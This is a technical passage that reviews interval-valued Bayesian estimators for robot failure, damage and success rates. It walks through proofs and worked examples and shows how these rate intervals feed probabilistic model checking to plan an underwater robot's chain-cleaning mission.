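which is always positive. A higher prior mean therefore always gives a higher posterior mean, so the lowest value uses λ_low and the highest uses λ_high. The derivative with respect to t0 is

(λ0·t − n) / (t + t0)²

The sign of the derivative with respect to t0 depends on whether λ0 is above or below the observed rate, n/t, but not on t0. As t0 increases, the posterior mean therefore only rises or only falls, so its extreme values are at t_low or t_high. If λ_high is above the observed rate, a stronger prior raises the posterior mean, so the highest value uses t_high. If λ_high is below the observed rate, a stronger prior lowers the posterior mean, so the highest value uses t_low.

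The table has the same form as the one for the brake components because both follow from the general result of Walter and Augustin. A high value meant a reliable component for the brake, but here it means a robot that fails often, so a safety argument depends on the upper bound.

### Ten failures and fifty failures

In an example with invented numbers, experts expect between 0.01 and 0.03 failed attempts per hour of cleaning, with a prior strength between 100 and 1,000 hours. The robot then cleans for 500 hours, during which they expect between 5 and 15 failures.

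If it fails ten times, the observed rate is 0.02, and both ends of the interval use the strength of 1,000 hours. The ends are (10 + 10)/1,500 and (10 + 30)/1,500, or about 0.013 and 0.027, so the interval is a third narrower than the range of prior means.

If the robot fails fifty times, the observed rate is 0.1, far above the expected range. The lower end of the interval is (50 + 10)/1,500, or 0.040. The upper end now uses the strength of 100 hours and is (50 + 3)/600, or about 0.088. The interval is more than twice as wide as the range of prior means, which reflects the conflict between the priors and the data. With the strength fixed at 1,000 hours, the interval would run from 0.040 to 0.053, no wider than after ten failures.

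Even the wider interval excludes the observed rate of 0.1. This always happens when the data conflict with the priors, because every posterior mean lies between a prior mean and the observed rate. If the robot fails more often than anyone expected, the upper end of the interval, here 0.088, is below the logged failure rate, so an assessor would be wrong to treat it as a cautious upper limit.

### How often the interval contains the true rate

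The interval has no guaranteed chance of containing the true rate. For the priors above, the Poisson formula gives the chance that a 500-hour record produces an interval with the true rate inside it:

| True rate (per hour) | Chance that the interval contains it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.8% |
| 0.03 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 18% |

The chance is very high if the true rate is in the middle of the experts' range, but only about 50% if the rate is at the upper edge.

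More testing can lower this chance. With a true rate of 0.02 and 50,000 hours of cleaning, it falls from 99.8% to about 26%, even though the experts were right. The posterior means all approach the observed rate, and the gap between them shrinks roughly as 1/t. The random error in the observed rate shrinks only as 1/√t, so it eventually exceeds the width of the interval. The estimate is still very accurate by then, but the interval is far too narrow to reflect the remaining error.

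One remedy is to calculate a 95% credible interval for each prior and report the range that covers them all. *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter, 2013) compares models using such combined intervals. After fifty failures, the combined interval in the example runs from about 0.03 to 0.11 and includes the observed rate. It accounts for random error as well as disagreement between priors, but there is still no guarantee, across all possible true rates, of how often such an interval will contain the true one.

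### The simulation experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the estimator with a true rate of 3 events per unit of time. Some of the prior ranges contained this rate, some were too high and some were too low. Prior strengths went from very weak (5 to 15 units of time) to very strong (1,500 to 2,500). Each test compared a narrow range of prior means with a wide one.

The intervals narrowed over time in every case. If the range of prior means contained the true rate, the interval converged on it, and the narrower range gave the narrower interval. If the range did not contain the true rate, the estimates moved toward it quickly under weak priors and slowly under strong ones.

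Theorem 2 shows how slow the recovery can be. Suppose experts expect 4 to 5 failures per hour and the observed rate is 3. The lower end of the interval starts 1 too high, and reducing that error to 0.1 takes nine times t_low, which is 45 hours for the weakest priors in the experiments and 13,500 hours for the strongest. The upper end takes longer because it depends on t_high.

In a second set of experiments, the true rate was 0.03, 0.3, 3 or 30, the prior strength was fixed at 1,000, and the prior range always contained the true rate. Zhao and colleagues report that higher rates gave smoother and narrower bounds. The bounds should be smoother because each event matters less when there are many. But as with the brake components, the width of the interval doesn't depend on the number of events when the strength is fixed, so any difference in width must come from the prior ranges or the scale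 of the plots.

A robot with a failure rate of 3 per hour fails about 300 times in 100 hours, so the main experiments are a poor guide to faults that occur once or twice in a mission. The simulated cleaning missions are closer to this case. Their priors have a strength of 10 to 20 units of time and a mean of 0.0163 to about 0.0179, equivalent to less than half an imaginary failure. If these values are the ends of the ranges, a single failed attempt in the first 10 units of cleaning time moves the interval to between 0.044 and 0.059, roughly three times the prior means. Because the priors are so weak, the robot's data count for more than the experts' opinion after 20 units of cleaning time.

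### What the method still assumes

The bounds hold for gamma priors and for mixtures of them. Walter shows that updating a mixture of priors gives a mixture of the updated priors, with new weights. The mean of that mixture lies between the means of its parts, so it stays inside the interval.

Priors of other shapes can give posterior means outside the interval. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is 0.01, and a 10% chance that the water jet is wrong for this kind of growth and the rate is 0.1. The mean of this prior is 0.019, within the range of 0.01 to 0.03. After fifty failures in 500 hours, the expert is almost certain that the jet is wrong, and the posterior mean is 0.1, compared with an upper bound of 0.088 from the gamma priors. Experts may be able to justify only a range of prior means, but the estimator also assumes a gamma shape that they may not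 believe in.

The method also assumes a constant failure rate. Suppose the robot fails 4 times in its first 400 hours and then, after its jet begins to wear out, 10 times in the next 100. The overall rate is 14/500, or 0.028 per hour, which is within the expected range, so there is no sign of conflict. The interval runs from 0.016 to 0.029, but the robot is now failing about 0.1 times per hour. Zhao and colleagues suggest detecting such changes with separate methods and then recalibrating the estimator.

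Failure rates may also differ between chains. The mission model allows for this, but the simulations use one rate for all chains because they are in the same area. If one chain is much more overgrown than the others, the shared estimate will be too low for that chain and too high for the rest.

### Confidence intervals and hierarchical priors

An assessor could instead use confidence intervals, which need no prior, or a hierarchical prior, which assigns a probability to each prior in the set. The table compares both methods with the set of gamma priors for 500 hours of cleaning. The confidence intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The hierarchical prior gives equal probability to the four gamma priors at the corners of the experts' ranges.

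| Failures | Posterior-mean interval | 95% confidence interval | Posterior mean from the hierarchical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0017 to 0.020 | 0 to 0.0074 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 0.013 to 0.027 | 0.0096 to 0.037 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.040 to 0.088 | 0.074 to 0.132 | 0.088 |

A confidence interval has a known error rate. If the Poisson model is right, the method produces an interval that contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Three independent 95% intervals would all be correct only about 86% of the time, so a model with several unknown rates needs simultaneous confidence intervals, which are wider so that they are all correct with the stated probability.

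Zhao and colleagues call their framework "superior" to simultaneous confidence intervals because it can use prior knowledge. This is an advantage when the knowledge is sound and data are scarce, but they report no experiment comparing the two, and their intervals have no equivalent to the error rate of confidence intervals. Prior knowledge doesn't always narrow the answer. After no failures, the upper end of the posterior-mean interval is almost three times the upper confidence limit, because one of the priors has the weight of 30 imaginary failures.

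Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, include both kinds of interval in a method for learning the probabilities of moves between states. Their intervals from sets of priors follow the same rule as IPSP and can widen when new data conflict with earlier estimates. The alternative intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a half-width of

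√(ln(2/γ) / (2N))

for N observations and an error probability γ. With 100 observations and γ = 0.05, this is 0.136. If twenty unknown probabilities have to share the same 5% error, each gets 0.25% and the half-width rises to 0.183. In return, the whole model is correct with a probability of at least 95%. (The formula in the paper divides the half-width, rather than γ, by the number of unknown probabilities. This would make the intervals narrower in larger models and seems to be a slip.)

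Suilen and colleagues point out that Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations from a fixed distribution, and they adapt the set-of-priors method to environments that change. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, prefer the intervals with a guarantee, noting that intervals from sets of priors are often tighter in practice but may not include the true model. They handle changing conditions by sampling many environments, such as different wind conditions for a drone, and then bounding the probability that performance in a new environment will fall below a stated level. For the underwater robot, this would mean collecting data in many different sea conditions. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) seeks to combine the strengths of both approaches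 by using partial prior knowledge while controlling error rates.

A hierarchical prior gives a full probability distribution for the failure rate, so an assessor can calculate, for example, the probability that the rate is above 0.05. Updating it also shifts weight towards the priors that predicted the data well. Generalised Bayesian inference keeps every prior in the set, however badly it predicted the data. For example, the prior with mean 0.03 and strength 1,000 hours gave a failure-free run of 500 hours a probability of only about five in a million. After such a run, that prior has almost no weight in the hierarchical model, but in generalised Bayesian inference it alone determines the upper end of the posterior-mean interval, 0.020.

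Walter objects that averaging over the priors produces a single precise prior, which hides the uncertainty that led the assessor to use several. The choice of weights also needs justification. He cites Walley's view that hierarchical models can be very useful when the quantity that distinguishes the priors has a clear meaning. For the robot, that quantity would have a clear meaning if it described how much failure rates vary from chain to chain. The robot could then use data from one chain to estimate the failure rate on the next without assuming that the two rates are equal. The weights are much harder to defend if the priors only represent different experts' guesses.

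Walter favours Cattaneo's proposal to keep the whole set of priors but rank them by relative plausibility, expressed as a likelihood. Priors that predicted the data badly get less weight, and the assessor does not have to average the rest into one.

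## Damage the robot has never caused: bounds from a few prior probabilities

A failed cleaning attempt wastes the underwater robot's time and energy. Its water jet could also damage the chain or the robot itself, which matters much more to a safety argument. Zhao and colleagues assume that such damage happens at most once, because engineers would change the robot or its mission after the first occurrence. The log therefore contains only the time t that the robot has spent cleaning without damage. If damage occurs at a constant rate λ, the probability of no damage in time t is e^(−λt).

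Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) that the data usable for estimating a robot's rate of catastrophic failure nearly always contain no such failures. After a catastrophic failure, developers normally redesign the robot, and the old data no longer describe it. Given only failure-free data, ordinary Bayesian estimators produce very optimistic results. If an assessor restarts the count after a redesign, the earlier damage should still lower the prior confidence in the new version.

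The gamma priors that suited failed cleaning attempts are a poor choice here. When no damage has been observed, the estimate depends heavily on the number of imaginary failures assumed in the prior, and that number is hard to justify for an event that has never happened.

### Stating only a few probabilities

Zhao and colleagues call their estimator for one-off events BIPP, short for "Bayesian inference using partial priors". The assessor divides the possible values of the rate λ into m intervals, with boundaries ε0, ε1, …, εm, and gives the probability θi that λ lies in interval i. The lowest boundary can be zero and the highest infinity. The set of priors contains every distribution with these probabilities, whatever its shape within each interval.

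For damage in the simulated missions, the assessor is 88% confident that the rate is below 10^−8, and assigns a 10% probability to rates between 10^−8 and 10^−7 and 2% to higher rates.

Safety engineers already use bands of this kind. The international standard IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels by the probability of failure per demand, which is between 0.01 and 0.1 for level 1 and between 0.001 and 0.01 for level 2.

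BIPP extends conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which reports only the least favourable value. BIPP gives both lower and upper bounds on the posterior mean, works in continuous time and accepts any number of prior intervals.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 gives both ends of the interval. The upper bound is the largest value of

sum of λi · e^(−λi·t) · θi, divided by the sum of e^(−λi·t) · θi

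where each λi can be anywhere in its own interval. This is the posterior mean for a prior that places each θi at a single rate. For the lower bound, each θi is instead split between the two ends of its interval, and a computer looks for the split that gives the smallest posterior mean.

The proof has to show that no other prior gives a more extreme result. The posterior mean is the prior average of λ·e^(−λt) divided by the prior average of e^(−λt). Both averages are sums over the intervals, so the proof can deal with one interval at a time.

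Let w be the likelihood e^(−λt). Then λ = −ln(w)/t, and the quantity on top becomes

g(w) = −w · ln(w) / t

Its second derivative is −1/(wt), which is always negative, so g is concave and its graph bends downward like an arch.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never greater than the function's value at the average. For any prior, we can move all the probability in one interval to the single rate whose likelihood equals the average likelihood there. The denominator of the posterior mean stays the same, while the numerator rises or stays the same. Doing this in every interval produces a prior with only m points whose posterior mean is at least as high.

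The lower bound uses a converse of Jensen's inequality. A concave curve lies above the straight line between any two of its points, so moving the probability in an interval to its two ends, in proportions that preserve the average likelihood, lowers the numerator or leaves it unchanged. Neighbouring intervals share a boundary, so the resulting prior has at most m + 1 points.

For example, one prior might give equal probability to damage rates of 0 and 0.002 per hour, while another puts all its probability on 0.000566 per hour. Both give a 57% chance of 1,000 hours without damage, but after such a run their posterior means are 0.00024 and 0.00057 per hour.

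Salako and Muhammad call such worst-case priors degenerate and note that they can place probability on an endpoint the interval excludes. In that case, no permitted prior reaches the bound, but some come arbitrarily close to it.

### Two intervals worked out in full

The simplest partial prior is a single statement, that λ is at most ε with probability θ.

The lower bound is then zero, however long the test lasts. A permitted prior can put probability θ on a failure rate at or extremely close to zero, and the rest on an enormous rate. Even a short run without damage almost rules out the enormous rate, so nearly all the posterior probability is at or extremely close to zero.

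For the upper bound, the theorem leaves two unknown rates, λ1 at or below ε and λ2 above it. Zhao and colleagues show that raising λ1 raises the posterior mean, so λ1 = ε at the maximum. They then simplify the expression to get a closed formula, which loosens the bound. They don't give the exact maximum, but it follows from the theorem in a few lines.

Let r = (1 − θ)/θ, the prior odds that the rate is above ε, and write λ2 as ε + u/t. The posterior mean becomes

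ε + (1/t) · r·u / (e^u + r)

The derivative with respect to u is zero when (u − 1)·e^u = r, and at that point the fraction r·u/(e^u + r) equals u − 1. The Lambert function W(z) is defined as the number w for which w·e^w = z, so u − 1 = W(r/e). The exact upper bound is therefore

ε + W((1 − θ)/(θe)) / t

For θ = 0.9, the Lambert term is 0.0393. The table shows the results for ε = 0.0001 per hour.

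| Hours without damage | Exact upper bound (per hour) | Closed formula in the paper | Worst-case rate for the remaining 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00049 | 0.00051 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000 | 0.00014 | 0.000145 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 0.000104 | 0.000111 | 0.00020 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001004 | 0.000111 | 0.00011 |

The last column shows where the worst-case prior places the 10% probability that the rate exceeds ε. A much higher rate would probably have caused damage by now, and a rate barely above ε would hardly raise the mean. The rate that raises the mean most is slightly more than 1/t above ε, so it falls as the test continues.

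The posterior probability of that higher rate is W/(1 + W), or 3.8%, in every row. In the worst case, longer testing reduces how high that rate can be but never reduces its probability below this value.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues cite a similar result for road miles. It has the same two-point form, but a computer has to find the second point numerically. The robot's two-point prior is the worst one only for the posterior mean. Suppose the assessor instead wants the probability, after 1,000 hours, that the rate is below 0.0005. The prior with the worst mean gives 96%, but the worst prior for this claim, which has its 10% just above 0.0005, gives 93%.

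### The floor at ε

The exact upper bound approaches ε but never falls below it. In the example, the bound would still be 0.0001 per hour after a billion hours without damage, although such a record would be overwhelming evidence of a lower rate. This is because the set contains a prior that puts its whole 90% at 0.0001. The set therefore has the same problem as a completely unrestricted set of priors, but only between 0 and ε.

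A prior with a definite shape has no such floor. An exponential distribution with a mean of about 0.000043, which is a gamma distribution with one imaginary failure, also gives a 90% probability to rates below 0.0001. Because of the assumed shape alone, its posterior mean is well below the exact upper bound. It is 0.000042 after 1,000 hours without damage, less than a third of the bound, and 0.000008 after 100,000 hours, about a twelfth of the bound.

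The upper bound can fall further if the assessor can justify another probability statement. For example, the assessor might split the 90% into a 50% probability that the rate is at most 0.00001 and a 40% probability that it is between 0.00001 and 0.0001. The upper bound is then 0.000087 after 1,000 hours, 0.000036 after 10,000 and 0.000012 after 100,000. It now approaches 0.00001, the top of the lowest interval.

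The closed formula levels off at a higher value, ε/θ, once t reaches 1/ε. This value is 11% above ε in the example and would be twice ε if θ were 0.5. Zhao and colleagues derive the formula by dropping the second term of the denominator, which can only raise the result, so it is safe to use as an upper bound. It also needs very little computing, which is useful on board a robot. The formula levels off at ε/θ because of the dropped term, not because of a limit on what the evidence can show.

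### Short missions and the last 2%

The floor hardly matters for the damage priors in the simulated missions, because a robot would have to clean for an extremely long time to get near a rate of 10^−8. For a short mission, the upper bound is approximately

0.0075 / t

This also follows from the theorem. The 2% probability of a rate above 10^−7 determines the result, because both lower intervals are so close to zero that they add almost nothing to the mean. The worst-case prior puts that 2% at a rate of about 1/t, and the Lambert term for odds of 0.02/0.98 is 0.0075.

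If the rates are per hour, the upper bound after ten hours of cleaning is 0.00075. The assessor was 88% sure that the robot's rate would not exceed 10^−8, and the upper bound is 75,000 times that. The lower bound is about 10^−9, so the upper bound is more than 700,000 times the lower one.

Lowering the first boundary from 10^−8 to 10^−9 would leave this upper bound practically unchanged, but halving the remaining probability from 2% to 1% would roughly halve it. The simulations add small random amounts to the priors, so the 88% can rise to 88.88% and the 10% to 10.1%. These small changes let the remaining probability be anything from about 1% to 2%, and the upper bound then varies from 0.0038/t to 0.0075/t.

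A justified maximum for the rate would help more. Suppose physical tests of the jet established that the damage rate could not exceed 0.001 per hour. The upper bound after ten hours would then be about 0.00002, almost forty times lower than without the maximum, because the worst-case prior could no longer assign the 2% to a rate of 0.1 per hour. Before any cleaning, the upper bound would also be about 0.00002 instead of infinite.

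The bound is less alarming when applied to the next mission. The probability of damage in a period is at most the expected rate of damage multiplied by the length of the period. So if the robot has cleaned for t hours without damage, the probability of damage in the next t hours is at most 0.75%, however short t is. This is still a large risk if the robot will clean thousands of chains.

### The sensitivity experiments

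Zhao and colleagues varied the partial prior and plotted both bounds against the time without an event. In their experiments with three intervals, the lower bound approaches zero. The upper bound falls steeply until t = 1/ε2, then more slowly until t = 1/ε1, and then levels off. This final stage follows their closed formula, which approaches ε1·(θ1 + θ2)/θ1. The table compares this plateau with the limit of the exact bound in Theorem 1.

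| What varied | Other settings | Plateau of the closed formula | Limit of the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 = 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | θ2 = 0.1, ε1 = 0.0002, ε2 = 0.001 | 0.00040, 0.00027, 0.00023, 0.000225 | 0.0002 in every case |
| θ2 = 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | θ1 = 0.1, ε1 = 0.0002, ε2 = 0.001 | 0.0004, 0.0008, 0.0014, 0.0018 | 0.0002 in every case |
| ε1 = 0.002, 0.001, 0.0005, 0.0002 | θ1 = θ2 = 0.3, with ε2 from 0.01 to 0.0005 | 0.004, 0.002, 0.001, 0.0004 | 0.002, 0.001, 0.0005, 0.0002 |
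| θ = 0.3 or 0.5, with two intervals | ε = 0.002 or 0.0002 | 3.3 times ε, or twice ε | ε |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that more confidence in the lowest interval makes the bound fall more steeply and end at a lower value. They are right about the steeper fall, but the lower final value comes from the closed formula. The exact bound approaches the boundary ε1 whatever the prior confidence θ1.

They also report that a larger θ2 leads to a higher upper bound in the long run. The exact bound does depend on θ2 for a while. After 10,000 units of time, it is about 0.00030 for θ2 = 0.8 and 0.00023 for θ2 = 0.1. But this gap shrinks towards zero as the test continues, while the closed formula stays at 0.0018 for θ2 = 0.8 and 0.0004 for θ2 = 0.1. With θ2 = 0.8, the formula is six times too high at 10,000 units. An assessor with a long record and a small θ1 should therefore calculate the exact bound,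 which takes only a small numerical search.

When the boundaries are high compared with 1/t, the plotted upper bound soon stops improving. Zhao and colleagues say this leaves no room for the estimate to improve later in the mission. The exact bound keeps falling, but never below half the plotted plateau in these examples, so their practical warning still holds. A partial prior with high boundaries can't support a claim about a very low rate.

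### Does the interval contain the true rate?

Zhao and colleagues claim that the true rates lie within BIPP's intervals. The sensitivity experiments can't confirm this, because they involve no true rate and only calculate bounds for a record without events. Theorem 1 proves only that the posterior mean lies between the bounds for every prior that satisfies the assessor's statements.

With two intervals, the claim is always true if the true rate is at most ε, because the lower bound is zero and the upper bound never falls below ε. If the true rate is above ε, the upper bound will eventually fall below it unless an event occurs first.

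Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the damage rate is at most 0.0001 per hour, but the true rate is 0.0005. The upper bound drops below the true rate after 98 hours, and the robot has a 95% chance of lasting that long without damage. It has a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 hours, when the upper bound would be 0.00014, less than a third of the true rate. The interval is reliable for robots that meet the goal of ε but is likely to be misleading for those that don't. If the 90% is well founded, about nine robots in ten meet the goal.

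The 2018 paper by Zhao, Robu and colleagues simulates an underwater robot whose true probability of catastrophic failure is known. The robot searches for a valve panel and turns its valves. Whenever it is in low-visibility water, the probability that its next step is a catastrophic failure is 0.00001. The assessor is 90% confident that this probability is exactly zero. After 49 simulated missions without a catastrophe, the conservative estimate was 0.000032, about three times the true value.

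That looks reassuring, but the result depends on when the simulation stopped. For this partial prior, the estimate after n failure-free steps is approximately

(1 − θ) / (θ·e·n)

or 0.041/n. There is no floor above zero, because the 90% is at zero itself. The estimate falls below the true probability after about 4,100 steps, and the simulated robot has a 96% chance of completing that many without a catastrophe. The method is conservative about everything that the partial prior leaves open, but not about the partial prior itself.

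Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) state this condition for a different tool, EPIK, in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*. EPIK derives priors for the individual steps of a task from what experts know about whole missions, such as an 80% success rate over 200 fruit-picking missions. They stress that its results for properties nobody has observed are sound only if the experts' figures are accurate and the model has the right structure. They consider this dependence unavoidable whenever experts supply a prior, and it applies equally to BIPP. EPIK currently produces full distributions, but they plan to extend it to interval methods.

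Even when the partial prior is sound, the true rate can exceed the upper bound, because the bound applies only to the mean of the rate. In the worst case after 1,000 hours, there is a 3.8% probability that the true rate is 0.0011, eight times the upper bound of 0.00014. An assessor who needs a rate that the robot is unlikely to exceed has to calculate a bound on the probability of exceeding it instead.

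### Tasks that a robot completes only once

The same likelihood applies to a favourable event that can happen only once, such as finishing the cleaning of a particular chain. The probability that the robot works for a time t without success is again e^(−λt), where λ is now the rate of success. The lower end of the interval is the pessimistic one, because a low rate means that the robot will probably need a long time. CBI gives only an upper bound on the rate, which doesn't limit how slow the robot might be, so Zhao and colleagues needed a two-sided estimator.

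A partial prior with two intervals is useless for this purpose, because its lower bound is always zero. With three intervals, the lower bound is positive. The prior that produces it puts θ1 at a rate of zero and θ3 at an infinitely high rate, but θ2 has to stay between ε1 and ε2. It goes to whichever of these boundaries gives the lower posterior mean:

ε · e^(−εt) · θ2 / (θ1 + e^(−εt) · θ2)

where ε is either ε1 or ε2.

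For cleaning a chain, the priors in the simulated missions start from a 10% probability that the success rate is below 0.12 per unit of time, 85% that it is between 0.12 and 0.90, and 5% that it is higher. Leaving out the small random additions, Theorem 1 gives these bounds:

| Time spent cleaning without success | Lower bound for the success rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.76 |
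| 5 | 0.078 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.23 |

Both bounds fall because each unit of time without success is evidence that the chain is hard to clean. The lower bound drops sharply between 5 and 10 units. A prior can put 85% of its probability on a rate of 0.90, but at that rate the robot would almost certainly have succeeded by then, so that rate becomes very unlikely. Most of the remaining probability is on a rate of zero, which means the robot can never clean the chain.

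In the paper's closed formula for the lower bound, the printed condition for choosing between ε1 and ε2 is the reverse of what the derivation in the supplement implies. After one unit of time, the printed condition selects ε2 and gives a lower bound of 0.70 instead of 0.106, so a controller that used it would greatly overestimate the pessimistic success rate. Calculating both values and taking the smaller avoids this error. For the simulated missions, Zhao and colleagues cite the theorem's own formulas, which don't involve this condition.

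Each chain has its own success rate in the mission model, so quick success on three chains does not change the estimate for the fourth. An assessor who thinks the chains are similar can use that evidence only by revising the partial prior for the next chain.

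## A six-chain inspection mission: using rate intervals to decide what the robot does

At each overgrown chain, the underwater robot must decide whether to clean it or move on. The decision depends on how likely the robot is to cause damage during the rest of the mission and how much energy it will use. Zhao and colleagues calculate both with a model of the whole mission, using the estimated rates of success, failure and damage. The robot rechecks this model before every cleaning attempt.

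### The mission as a Markov chain

In the continuous-time Markov chain for this mission, the robot can be inspecting a chain, cleaning it, preparing to retry or travelling to the next chain, and the mission ends in either "damage" or "finish". What happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the robot got there or how long it has been there.

If several moves are possible from a state, the total rate R is the sum of their rates. The robot leaves the state within time t with probability 1 − e^(−Rt), and the probability of each move is its rate divided by R. Suppose a cleaning attempt succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time, fails at 0.05 and causes damage at 0.001. The total is 0.251, so an attempt lasts about four units of time on average. It succeeds with probability 79.7%, fails with probability 19.9% and causes damage with probability 0.4%.

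A plan, which Zhao and colleagues call a configuration, marks each remaining chain "clean" or "skip". In the model, the robot keeps trying to clean a chain marked "clean" until it succeeds or causes damage. Inspecting, cleaning, preparing and travelling each use a stated amount of energy.

### From rates to the risk of a plan

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an outcome, or an expected cost, from such a model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the technique to work on randomised programs in the 1980s. Engineers state a requirement, such as "the probability of ever reaching the damage state is at most 0.05", in a formal language, and a program checks whether the model satisfies it.

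For a single chain, the calculation fits on one line. Let c, f and d be the rates of success, failure and damage, and let q be the probability that the robot eventually causes damage at this chain. Either the current attempt causes damage, or it fails and the robot is back where it started:

q = d/(c + f + d) + q · f/(c + f + d)

The solution is q = d/(c + d). The failure rate does not appear in it because a failed attempt only returns the robot to the same position. The rate still affects energy use, since the robot fails f/(c + d) times on average and each failure leads to another attempt.

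With the rates above, q is about 0.5%. If all six chains need cleaning and the plan is to clean them all, the probability of damage during the mission is 1 − (1 − q)^6, or 2.9%.

### What changes when the rates are intervals

Now suppose the success rate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 and the damage rate anything from 0.0001 to 0.002. The probability q is highest when damage is most frequent and success least frequent, which gives 0.002/0.102, or about 2%. It is lowest, about 0.03%, in the opposite case. The probability of damage across all six chains is then between 0.2% and 11%.

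The limit in the simulated mission is 5%. A robot that used the single estimates would plan to clean all six chains, while one that had to keep the whole interval below the limit could plan to clean only two.

In this small formula, it is obvious which end of each rate interval gives the worst result. In a larger model, raising a rate may increase the risk in one part of the mission and reduce it in another. Zhao and colleagues therefore use PRISM-PSY, a model checker that accepts intervals for the rates.

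Intervals are also useful because a small error in a rate can become a large error in the result. The fruit-picking robot that Gerasimou and Zhao use as an example shows this well. It reaches the right position with probability 0.9, and each pick then fails with probability x. If it always repositions itself and retries after a failed pick, it eventually succeeds with probability

0.9 · (1 − x) / (1 − 0.9x)

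Raising x from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers this probability by only 0.006. Raising x from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers it by 0.16, because the robot needs many tries when x is high and risks a positioning failure on each one.

The interval calculation correctly carries the ends of the rate intervals through the model, but those ends bound the posterior mean of each rate, and the damage probability at the mean rate can differ greatly from the mean damage probability. Suppose the damage rate is 0.001 and the success rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.2. At the mean success rate of 0.11, q is 0.9%. The average of q over the two cases is 2.6%, because damage is much more likely at a chain that is hard to clean. The expected probability of damage can therefore exceed the upper end of the mission interval, even if every prior is sound.

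### Three attempts at chain 3

In the simulated mission, the robot inspects six chains arranged in a hexagon. A plan is feasible if the probability of damage is at most 5% and the expected energy use does not exceed the energy remaining. The robot chooses the feasible plan that cleans the most chains, breaking ties at random.

At chain 3 the robot considers eight plans. All eight include cleaning chain 3, and each of the other three chains can be cleaned or skipped, according to the project page, *Robotic Mission*.

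| Attempt at chain 3 | Feasible configurations | Those that clean the most chains | Chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 8 | 1 | 1 | Failed |
| Second | 2 to 8 | 2, 3 and 5 | 3, at random | Failed |
| Third | 4 to 8 | 5 | 5 | Succeeded |

Configuration 1 cleans all four remaining chains. The pattern of ties suggests that configurations 2, 3 and 5 each clean three, skipping chains 6, 5 and 4 respectively. The published plots mark the excluded plans as exceeding the energy limit, which makes sense because each failed attempt uses energy. If this reading of the numbering is right, skipping chain 4 saved more energy than skipping chain 5 or 6.

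When the robot reached the last chain, it had cleaned three chains and skipped one, and one had not needed cleaning.

The robot's rule does not always maximise the number of cleaned chains, because the robot considers skipping the current chain only if every plan that includes cleaning it is infeasible. After two failures at chain 3, it did not consider moving on to chains 4, 5 and 6, which would also have meant cleaning three chains. With less energy left, the same rule could make the robot use all of it on one difficult chain when it could have cleaned two easier ones.

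### When the robot gives up

In a separate supplementary example, Zhao and colleagues follow the robot through repeated failures at one chain. For one plan, the interval for the probability of avoiding damage widens slightly over the first three attempts. At the fourth attempt, it crosses the 95% threshold. No feasible plan is left, and the robot skips the chain.

The formula for q can show how this happens. The table uses the priors from the simulated mission, without their small random additions, for a robot that has already cleaned other chains for 20 units of time without damage.

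| Time at this chain without success | Lowest success rate | Highest damage rate | Highest probability of damage at this chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.00035 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.00030 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0.0057 | 0.00027 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.00025 | 21% |

The risk rises because the lowest success rate falls much faster than the highest damage rate, and q depends on the ratio of the two. Zhao and colleagues also point to the faster fall of the success rate, but they say that the intervals for both rates widen. With these priors, both intervals narrow in absolute terms.

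The 21% risk also comes from a model in which the robot keeps trying to clean a chain that may be impossible to clean, until it eventually causes damage. The real robot would never do this, because its controller reconsiders after each failure. If the robot has failed three times in its 30 units of cleaning, the risk from one more attempt is at most about 0.4%. Giving up may still be sensible because of the energy another attempt would use, but a model with a limit on retries would give a more realistic estimate of the danger.

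Under the same priors, the upper bound on the damage rate is infinite at the start of a mission, when no cleaning is on record, so no plan that includes cleaning can meet the 5% limit. If all six chains need cleaning, the robot needs about eight units of damage-free cleaning on record before a plan to clean them all becomes feasible.

### The cost of checking every plan

Zhao and colleagues measured the computing time over ten runs. They report that the robot analyses 64 configurations at the first chain and 32 at the second, and that the number halves at each further chain. The model checker takes nearly all the time, and the two estimators add almost nothing.

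The figure of 64 counts both choices for all six chains. If every plan must include the current chain, as at chain 3, there should be only 32 plans at the first chain. Either way, the number doubles with each additional chain. A mission with 20 chains would start with 524,288 plans even if the current chain is always included.

Much of this work seems avoidable. The robot skips a chain only if no plan that includes cleaning it is feasible. The least demanding such plan is to clean this chain and skip all the others, so checking that plan alone should be enough to decide between cleaning and skipping. The robot needs the full list only to plan for later chains, and it will recalculate that plan anyway.

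Another option is a Markov decision process, a model that leaves the robot's choices open so that the model checker can search for the best policy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear trend in robotics towards using model checking this way, including with competing objectives such as battery life and mission time.

### An earlier robot that turned valves

The mission model developed from the group's 2019 conference paper on a valve-turning robot. In that paper, Zhao and colleagues used a discrete-time Markov chain, which gives each transition a probability rather than a rate. They arranged its states in three layers: normal operation, unsafe conditions such as muddy water, and failures. Engineers can take the normal-operation layer from the robot's planning software and the other two from a conventional safety analysis.

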